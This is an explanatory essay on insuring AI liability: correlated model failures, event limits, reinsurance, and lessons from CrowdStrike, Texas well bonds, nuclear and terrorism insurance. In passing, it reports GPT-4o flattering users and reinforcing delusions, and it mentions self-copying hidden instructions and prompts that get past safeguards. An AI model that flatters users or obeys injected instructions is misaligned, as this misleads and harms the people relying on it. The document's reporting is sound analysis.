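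Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a comparison with random guessing exaggerates what the models have in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this when they tested 38 newer models. They measured agreement on a scale from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, the highest possible. Pairs of models whose writing shared the most patterns averaged 0.17, and pairs that shared the fewest averaged 0.09. An insurer might therefore learn more from comparing models' output than from knowing who made them, though nobody has yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models prevents failures.

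*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much more overlap in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Part of the overlap probably comes from the questions, because forecasters who sensibly give an unlikely event a low probability will all be wrong when it happens.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if the same gap in knowledge caused the errors. Across 24 models, hardly any grouping remained after controlling for overall skill and a preference for certain answer letters. Independently drawn answers from a single model showed none.

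That last result is reassuring for insurers. A chatbot that gives bad advice in one conversation in 10,000 will cause claims at a fairly steady rate, so an ordinary premium can cover them even if every policyholder uses that chatbot. The danger is a change that affects all users at once, and quiz results don't show how often that happens.

### A shared model, a shared attack and a court ruling

A developer can change a shared model for every customer overnight. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, but withdrew the update a week later because the model flattered users and reinforced some people's delusions. A model can also become unavailable. CSIS notes that the US government used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Insurers can reduce these losses by spreading policies across developers and having policyholders adopt updates at different times. If the 800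 policyholders installed an update in four weekly batches and the first batch revealed the fault, the loss would be $200m instead of $800m.

A single attack can work on several developers' models. Researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and prompts that get past many models' safeguards. A flaw in a widely used tool can also expose many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues cite one that could have leaked customer data from any agent built on Salesforce's agent product. They report that security researchers found most such flaws before criminals exploited them on a large scale, and that none has caused a major loss. But attackers choose when to strike, so a few years without a major loss are weak evidence that the risk is low. Staggering updates increases this risk, because policyholders who update later remain exposed to attacks that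 the others have already blocked. An insurer should therefore ask policyholders to install security fixes immediately and delay only changes to how the model behaves.

A court ruling can raise what policyholders owe without any new accident. Suppose an insurer expects $10m of claims a year, assuming that victims win one case in five, and an appeals court's decision raises that to three in five. Expected claims triple to $30m. The insurer can charge more at the next renewal, but the ruling may also apply to accidents under old policies. If five years of accidents are still unsettled, the insurer owes an extra $100m that it never charged for. Spreading policies across AI models would not help. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Insurers can protect themselves with claims-made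 policies, which cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, but a policyholder who later can't renew may have no cover for an old accident.

### NotPetya and CrowdStrike

In June 2017 Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world and did about $10bn of damage, by the US government's estimate. Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' losses, put the insured part at more than $3bn, mostly under policies that didn't mention cyberattacks. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4bn under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled the following year.

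Insurers responded mainly by changing their contracts. Lloyd's required clearer wording in property policies and told its cyber insurers that, from March 2023, their policies must exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks.

The CrowdStrike outage is a closer parallel to a bad model update because it involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4bn and had insurance for only 10% to 20% of it. Another firm, CyberCube, estimated cyber insurers' losses at $0.4bn to $1.5bn.

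Insurers paid so little partly because cyber policies typically cover lost income only after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours. With a ten-hour waiting period, a company losing $100,000 an hour would receive nothing for a nine-hour stoppage and $1m for a 20-hour one. A waiting period would be much less useful to insurers if an AI model kept running but gave wrong answers for a month.

After the outage, insurers looked more closely at which suppliers their customers had in common and at how their policies treated failures not caused by an attack, but competition kept cyber premiums falling. CrowdStrike made a more useful change when it began releasing such updates in stages and letting customers delay them. Angry customers probably influenced this decision more than insurers did. Delta Air Lines, which said it had lost $500m, sued CrowdStrike directly. CrowdStrike replied that their contract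 limited its liability to a few million dollars, but in 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence.

Insurers have no comparable AI disaster to learn from. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that they can estimate the size of correlated AI losses only from analogies such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. Loss figures from the faulty CrowdStrike update may understate AI losses, because a wrong answer is often harder to notice than a crashed computer.

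### Event limits, exclusions, reinsurance and bonds

An insurer can limit its loss from a shared failure by capping the total it will pay or by excluding the failure from coverage. The table shows both for the example of 1,000 policies.

| Arrangement | Expected claims per year | Claims in a one-in-200 year | Extra charge per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses independent | $10m | $19m | $700 |
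| 800 policyholders share one model | $10m | $802m | $63,000 |
| Three unrelated models split the 800 | $10m | $270m | $21,000 |
| One shared model, with a $100m limit on each model failure | $3m | $102m | $8,000 |
| One shared model, with model failures excluded | $2m | $6m | $300 |

An ordinary aggregate limit caps what one policyholder can claim in a year, but 800 policies with $1m limits still expose the insurer to $800m in claims. To cap its total loss from one event, the insurer needs a limit on all policyholders' claims combined. With a $100m event limit, 800 policyholders who each lost $1m would receive $125,000 each. A deployer can't tell in advance how much protection it is buying, since its payout depends on how many others the failure hits. Chubb has dealt with this in cyber insurance since 2021 by giving each policy a separate limit for widespread events. The customer then knows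 its limit in advance, although the insurer's total exposure still grows with the number of policies.

Event limits often lead to disputes over what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 customers of one deployer the same false advice, costing each $100,000. The deployer's policy pays up to $1m per event after a $10,000 deductible, so the insurer owes $1m if this is one event and $4.5m if it is 50. Trout and colleagues suggest settling such questions in the policy, for example by stating whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

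Excluding failures of the underlying model costs the insurer almost nothing, but leaves the deployer without cover for failures it can't prevent. The insurer may also struggle to prove that the model caused a failure. Trout and colleagues propose rerunning the same prompts on the model without the deployer's instructions and tools. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 40 of 100 reruns. If the model alone does so in 30, it is probably the main cause and the exclusion applies. If it does so in only five, the pharmacy's setup is probably the cause and the insurer has to pay. This comparison requires logs, and Trout and colleagues consider the exclusion effectively unenforceable without them.

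Reinsurance lets an insurer pass part of a large loss to another company, which pools it with unrelated losses. Suppose ten insurers each have a 1% chance of losing $700m. If their losses have unrelated causes, such as a hurricane in Florida and an earthquake in Japan, two will seldom happen in the same year. A reinsurer could then cover all ten with about $700m of capital, and each insurer would pay $5.6m a year. If all ten insurers' losses came from the same AI model, the reinsurer would need $7bn, and each insurer would pay $56m a year.

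An AI failure doesn't make hurricanes or earthquakes more likely, so a reinsurer can add the risk of one AI model failing to a large collection of other risks at a reasonable cost, as long as the AI risk stays small compared with the rest. CSIS therefore goes too far in concluding that traditional pooling does not work when so many companies depend on the same model. Reinsurance more often fails because contracts usually last only a year, so reinsurers can withdraw after a disaster, as many did from terrorism cover after 2001.

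With a catastrophe bond, investors put, say, $100m into a trust and receive interest from the insurer, which takes the money if a specified disaster happens. The insurer doesn't have to worry about whether the investors can pay, because the money is already in the trust. But the first publicly traded cyber bonds, in late 2023, paid investors roughly 9% to 13% a year on top of money-market returns. At those rates, an insurer would pay $9m to $13m a year for $100m of protection against a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, when the average payout would be $1m a year. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

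The disaster that triggers payment is also hard to define. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, but Leung and colleagues point out that AI has no accepted equivalent. A bond that pays when a developer's service is down for 12 hours would pay in full for a harmless outage but pay nothing if the service gave bad medical advice for a month. Most of the 2023 cyber bonds avoid this mismatch by paying according to the insurer's actual losses. Investors then have to trust the insurer's choice of customers, and for liability claims they might wait years to learn whether they will get their money back.

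### Whether insurers inspect developers or exclude their failures

Correlation can give an insurer a strong reason to care about a developer's safety. If better testing halved the chance that the shared model fails, from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer with 800 of its users would expect to save $4m a year in claims. An insurer with only ten of them would save $50,000. The first insurer could afford an inspection like METR's, which used $400,000 of computing. Fire insurers had the same reason to start grading cities after the Baltimore fire.

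But other insurers would benefit from the safer model without paying for the inspection, and the developer might not let the inspectors in. An insurer can write an exclusion without anyone's help, and in the example doing so would save it about $63m a year in the cost of capital alone. An insurer acting on its own will therefore usually prefer the exclusion. Insurers could share the cost of inspections through a joint research body, as car insurers do with crash tests. Trout and colleagues recommend such a body for AI.

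So far, insurers that have noticed this risk are mostly avoiding it. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of several insurers, report that the market now controls correlated AI losses with low limits and with exclusions, such as those for widespread outages at developers. Leung and colleagues predict exclusions for such events rather than describing them as established practice, but they worked from public materials and could easily have missed existing ones.

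Insurers' existing inspections mainly concern individual products and deployers. According to CSIS, Beazley asks applicants how they govern their use of AI, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Both practices could prevent losses, but neither requires the insurer to examine a model that thousands of other companies also use.

Many insurers do nothing about the problem. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from policies that didn't mention AI. An insurer with many such policies could face a loss like the $800m in the example while charging premiums that assume its worst year would cost $19m.

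Excluding model failures from coverage also rules out subrogation, so each deployer would itself have to sue the developer and would face the liability cap in its contract. The developer could then be under less pressure to prevent a failure that hits 800 customers than a fault that hits one.

An event limit preserves some of the insurer's incentive to prevent losses. Halving the chance of a model failure would still save the insurer $0.5m a year in expected claims with the $100m limit, but nothing with an exclusion. The $0.5m is slightly more than the cost of the computing for an inspection like METR's.

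## Requiring developers to insure and paying for catastrophes

A developer that could never pay for the harm it might cause saves money by staying uninsured, as the first worked example showed. A government can prevent this by requiring every developer to prove that someone will pay. Texas imposed such a requirement on its oil and gas producers, and the results are the best evidence of its effects.

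### Oil wells in Texas

An old oil well can leak into groundwater unless someone plugs it. Texas producers had a duty to plug their wells, but a small company could go bankrupt and leave the job to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Companies with few assets typically bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the company failed without cleaning up. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

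In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used those renewal dates to separate the rule's effect from those of oil prices and other events. A company's renewal month depended on when it had first applied for a licence, so companies couldn't choose whether to comply early or late.

In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, up from 17% the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. The smallest 80% of producers cut their output by about 5% after posting a bond.

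The environment benefited too. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about three. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) found that violations of water protection rules fell by a third among the smallest 80% of producers, with no meaningful change among large producers. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, but this figure is less certain because it compares the whole state before and after the law. With Louisiana as a comparison, the reduction is 51%.

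Insurers contributed mainly by charging more to companies with weak finances or bad safety records. Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015) explains that if insurers can't observe how careful a company is, a compulsory bond works like a tax. It drives some dangerous companies out of business but doesn't make the rest more careful. A law that forced AI developers to insure before insurers could judge their safety might have the same limited effect.

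A bond also differs from liability insurance in that the insurer can usually demand its payout back from the company, so the company still bears the loss if it survives. The evidence from Texas is therefore stronger for making companies able to pay than for insuring them.

The Texas rule didn't solve the problem. By April 2026 the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, according to Mother Jones' *Texas Is Lousy With Podunk Oil Wells, Creating Headaches for Landowners* (2026). *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, the required bonds didn't cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Companies can also pass the liability on. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells often go to low-revenue companies, and the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might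 likewise put its riskiest model into a subsidiary with few assets, so a law would need to cover the whole corporate group.

### What reactor owners pay after an accident

American reactor owners have to prove that they can pay much larger sums. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, compensation for the public comes in layers:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500m for each site, up from $450m before 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society.
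2. If that runs out, the owners of all 95 participating reactors pay up to $158m per reactor, wherever the accident happened. The two layers together provide $15.5bn, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A 5% surcharge can raise the total to just over $16bn.
3. Beyond that, the owners owe nothing. Congress has committed itself only to decide whether victims need more help, the NRC explains.

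The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses reactors. Both Trout and colleagues and CSIS describe the government as the final layer of the scheme, but the act guarantees only a decision, not payment. No accident has yet reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71m after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The U.S. Code (2018) sets the first layer of liability insurance for large reactors at the most that private sources will sell. This is a useful model for AI because the requirement can rise as insurers gain confidence. That confidence may grow slowly, though, as Trout notes that nuclear insurers offer little more cover now than in 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

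Three organisations inspect American reactors. The NRC stations inspectors at every plant. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that sells the first layer of insurance, employs engineers whose reports influence premiums. After Three Mile Island, plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspection teams include engineers on loan from other owners. INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the owners' chief executives but not to the public.

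Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the plant owners' mutual insurer, covers damage to their plants but not harm to the public. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

These private inspections worked best when a regulator backed them. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

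### Whether the cap weakens care

Critics call the limit on reactor owners' liability a subsidy, because owners don't have to pay for insurance against the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190bn, more than ten times the American limit. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22m a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes revised that to $2.3m in 1998, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000. The true figure depends on how likely the worst accidents are, which nobody knows.

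Supporters reply that the cap brought private money into nuclear power, and that an owner already has a lot to lose in an accident. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $100bn accident by one in 100,000 is worth $1m a year to society. An owner who would lose a $5bn plant gains $50,000 a year from the precaution, and avoiding a $166m share of the second layer adds less than $2,000. If the owner had another $15bn of assets, removing the cap and the pool would add about $150,000 a year to that gain.

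The cap therefore weakens care, but even without it the owner would pay for only a fifth of what the precaution is worth. Pooling weakens care further, since each owner pays the same share whoever caused the accident, but it also gives the owners of 95 reactors a reason to worry about each other's safety. Most of the pressure to take a precaution like this one has to come from the NRC's rules.

### Terrorism insurance after 2001

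Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5bn, according to Trout. Insurers then rushed to exclude terrorism or charge far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750m of cover. Afterwards it could get only $150m of cover, for $6.9m. Trout and colleagues add that some construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without terrorism insurance.

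Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and after a large attack the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a national limit of $100bn a year. The government charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call this a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Pool Re, the British scheme founded in 1993, charges insurers for its cover.

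A free guarantee would be riskier for AI than for terrorism because a developer can make a catastrophe more likely by testing its model less carefully, whereas the owner of an office tower doesn't decide whether terrorists attack it.

### Five designs for AI

Weil wants the government to require every developer of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers are solvent. Insurers would decide what counts as safe and could hire outside evaluators. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year, and a large training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

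Trout proposes a narrower requirement, under which only a few developers would each have to buy at least about $2bn of cover, and only against listed catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use captive insurers. Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but he expects a shortage above about $500m. He therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to make the insurance industry set up a compulsory pool if they don't.

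He contrasts this with a law that required many developers and deployers to carry about $100m of insurance for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete to sell those policies and learn about the risk from claims as they came in, while the largest developers would use captive insurers. Many companies would be insured under such a law, but insurers would probably do little inspection.

Weil and Trout and colleagues both discuss shared liability, under which other developers would pay whatever the one at fault could not. Weil also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for a catastrophe it nearly caused. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but put it into effect only once there is enough loss data. In the version CSIS takes from Trout and colleagues, private insurance would pay about the first $500m, an industry pool the next tens of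 billions, and the government the rest.

To compare the designs, suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $20bn after an accident. Compulsory cover is $2bn, the industry pool holds $20bn, and the government's share has no limit.

| Design | Who inspects | Who pays for a $1bn loss | Who pays for a $50bn loss | Who pays for a $1tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, or evaluators it hires | Insurer | Insurer $2bn, developer $20bn, victims $28bn | Insurer and developer $22bn, victims $978bn |
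| Developers' mutual | Mutual, with engineers on loan from members | Mutual | Mutual $2bn, developer $20bn, victims $28bn | Mutual and developer $22bn, victims $978bn |
| Shared liability | Other developers, if they get access | Developer at fault | Developer at fault $20bn, the other four $7.5bn each | All five developers $100bn, victims $900bn |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Nobody beforehand; a court afterwards | Developer | Developer $20bn, victims $30bn | Developer $20bn, victims $980bn |
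| Federal backstop | Insurers and licensed verifiers | Insurer $0.5bn, pool $0.5bn | Insurer $0.5bn, pool $20bn, government $29.5bn | Insurer and pool $20.5bn, government $979.5bn |

A legislature could combine several of these. Weil himself would add shared liability, punitive damages and a backstop to compulsory insurance.

### How each design could fail

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its limit. Suppose a precaution halves a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1tn catastrophe. It would save society an expected $500m a year, but it would save an insurer with a $2bn limit only $1m in expected claims, and a developer with $20bn at stake only $10m. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such extreme risks, and wants the government to keep supervising those risks directly.

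In a mutual with five equal members, a developer that causes a $2bn loss bears $400m of it. That is a much larger share than a mill or reactor owner bears, so a small mutual should have less trouble with moral hazard. But the members are fierce competitors, and they would have to show each other's engineers how they build their models. The largest could also use the mutual's rules to keep a newcomer out. And the mutual might need more money from its members just after an AI disaster had wiped out much of their market value.

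Shared liability gives developers a good reason to inspect each other. If better testing at one developer cut the yearly chance of the $50bn accident by 0.1 percentage points, the other four would save a total of $30m a year. But they can't inspect each other unless the law gives them that right, and without it careful developers would pay for accidents that careless ones cause.

Punitive damages for near misses can, in theory, make a developer pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Suppose a careless practice creates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1tn catastrophe, or $1bn of expected harm a year, and causes a near miss about once in 20 years. An award of $20bn for each near miss, which the developer could only just afford, would also cost it $1bn a year on average.

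A court would have difficulty setting the award because it would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the real chance were one in 10,000, the right award would be $2bn. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation for actual harm, and a near miss may do little actual harm. Developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses. In states such as California, insurers are not allowed to pay punitive damages, so the threat would influence developers but not their insurers.

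A government backstop has value even if no catastrophe happens, which CSIS overlooks when it argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right. If the $50bn accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the backstop is worth $29.5m a year, and a developer that gets it free has less reason to prevent the accident. The government could charge developers for it and charge safer ones less, but it would then face the same pricing problem as an insurer. Trout and colleagues point out that voters would expect a rescue after a disaster anyway, so an explicit backstop at least lets the government demand fees and safety measures in return.

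The law would also have to define the event that triggers payment. CSIS cites the long dispute over Merck's NotPetya claim as a warning against leaving this unclear in a contract.

### Verifiers that developers hire

Several legislatures have considered a different approach, in which the government licenses private organisations to check developers' safety. These verifiers are experts, but they don't pay for accidents. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and funded the CSIS paper that recommends it.

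The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit them and report to federal officials. CSIS describes a June draft under which verifiers would return every six months and developers could be fined up to $1m per violation per day. That draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

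California's SB 813 would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, but it failed. Connecticut passed a milder law, under which the state may license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Companies will be able to use the verifiers' findings as evidence in court. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified company isn't liable unless the claimant has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the verifier.

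Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and so would pick lenient ones. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. The ban on owning shares removes one conflict of interest but leaves a bigger one, because a strict verifier could still lose its customers.

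A legislature could reduce this problem without involving insurers. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI audit is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but a government could still assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

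Liability shields are a separate danger. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer has little reason to take precautions the certificate doesn't require, and its insurer has little reason to look for them. If the developer stayed fully liable, verifiers and insurers could work well together. The insurer could use the verifier's report, as CSIS suggests, and would still lose money if the report was wrong.

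### Direct regulation

A regulator can require a precaution worth $500m to society even though no insurer or developer would gain that much from it. It can also act before anyone has suffered a loss, and stop a developer rich enough to ignore insurance premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff favour regulation because of cyber insurance's record.

The main objection is that governments lack people who understand the most advanced models. Trout points out that insurers lack them too, since most such experts work for developers. He also worries that private inspection could leave governments with even less expertise. Illinois and New York already require outside audits of frontier developers, but CSIS notes that neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence.

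Nuclear power suggests that governments can, to some extent, use both regulators and insurers. Reactor owners have compulsory insurance, a mutual insurer and peer inspections, but they also need a licence from an agency that can shut their reactors down. Weil would leave regulators only the risks that premiums don't reflect, but by the arithmetic above, those include the most important ones.

### What developers want

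Developers' standard contracts cap what they owe customers, which is good evidence of what they want from liability law. In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for liability protections for developers that cooperate voluntarily with the government. Google argued that deployers are often better placed than developers to manage the risks of how they use a model. Weil reports that some developers have said they are open to well-designed government requirements. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped write the report by Trout and colleagues, which suggests a mutual insurer for developers, but they did not commit their employers to it.

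Anthropic called for mandatory checks on AI in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Sellers suggests that the company's position on liability may matter most to insurers. Mandatory checks could come with full liability, as Weil wants, or with a liability shield like the one in SB 813. Under full liability, insurers would have far more to pay for and far more reason to inspect.

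### Pricing, lobbying and newcomers

Insurers have priced some rare disasters reasonably well. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers seemed to expect one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, so insurers may have looked well informed merely because they were cautious. Getting the average right also doesn't prove that they could tell a safe reactor from a dangerous one.

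Insurers have done much worse with disasters they had not thought about than with those they had planned for. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped well with COVID-19, but insurers that covered businesses' lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some lost heavily. Trout therefore wants a law that makes insurers search systematically for new threats.

Weil argues that insurers can charge more when they are unsure of the risk. Suppose an insurer charges 8% for the $2bn of cover, or $160m a year, when the real chance of a total loss is 1% and expected claims are $20m. He regards this extra charge as a tax on developers whose systems are hard to assess. It would encourage openness only if the insurer cut premiums for developers that let it investigate their systems.

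Some people fear that insurers would use their political influence to weaken liability law. Trout replies that claimants' lawyers also lobby, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence by insurers. Price-Anderson gives more cause for concern, because Congress capped nuclear plant owners' liability in the same law that required them to insure. A mutual owned by AI developers would have a strong reason to lobby for a similar cap.

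The largest developers could easily afford compulsory cover. At a premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, $2bn of cover would cost $120m to $200m a year, or about one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a startup could not pay that. If the startup is dangerous and has no money to compensate victims, keeping it out of the market may be good for society, as it probably was in Texas. But if insurers can't tell safe startups from dangerous ones, they will keep out both. With fewer developers, more deployers would also depend on the same models, which makes correlated losses worse. Trout suggests scaling the required cover to a developer's level of activity, which would help small companies as long as their models are less dangerous.

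### Losses that nobody could pay

COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16tn, according to Weil, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. The federal government could borrow $1tn to compensate victims, since it borrowed several times that during the pandemic, but the payment would come too late to make anyone more careful. If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the courts, there would be no compensation.

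Weil answers that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses also prevent many extreme ones. Better security against theft, stronger isolation during tests and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved weaknesses in exactly these areas. He is probably right about those precautions, but others may reduce only one kind of loss. A developer that taught its chatbot to invent fewer facts would face fewer lawsuits but might be no less likely to lose control of its most capable model. If it refused to train a model that could help someone design a pathogen, it would give up revenue, and its insurer would save almost nothing in expected claims. A developer is likely to show that kind of restraint only if a regulator requires it or the developer feels morally obliged to.
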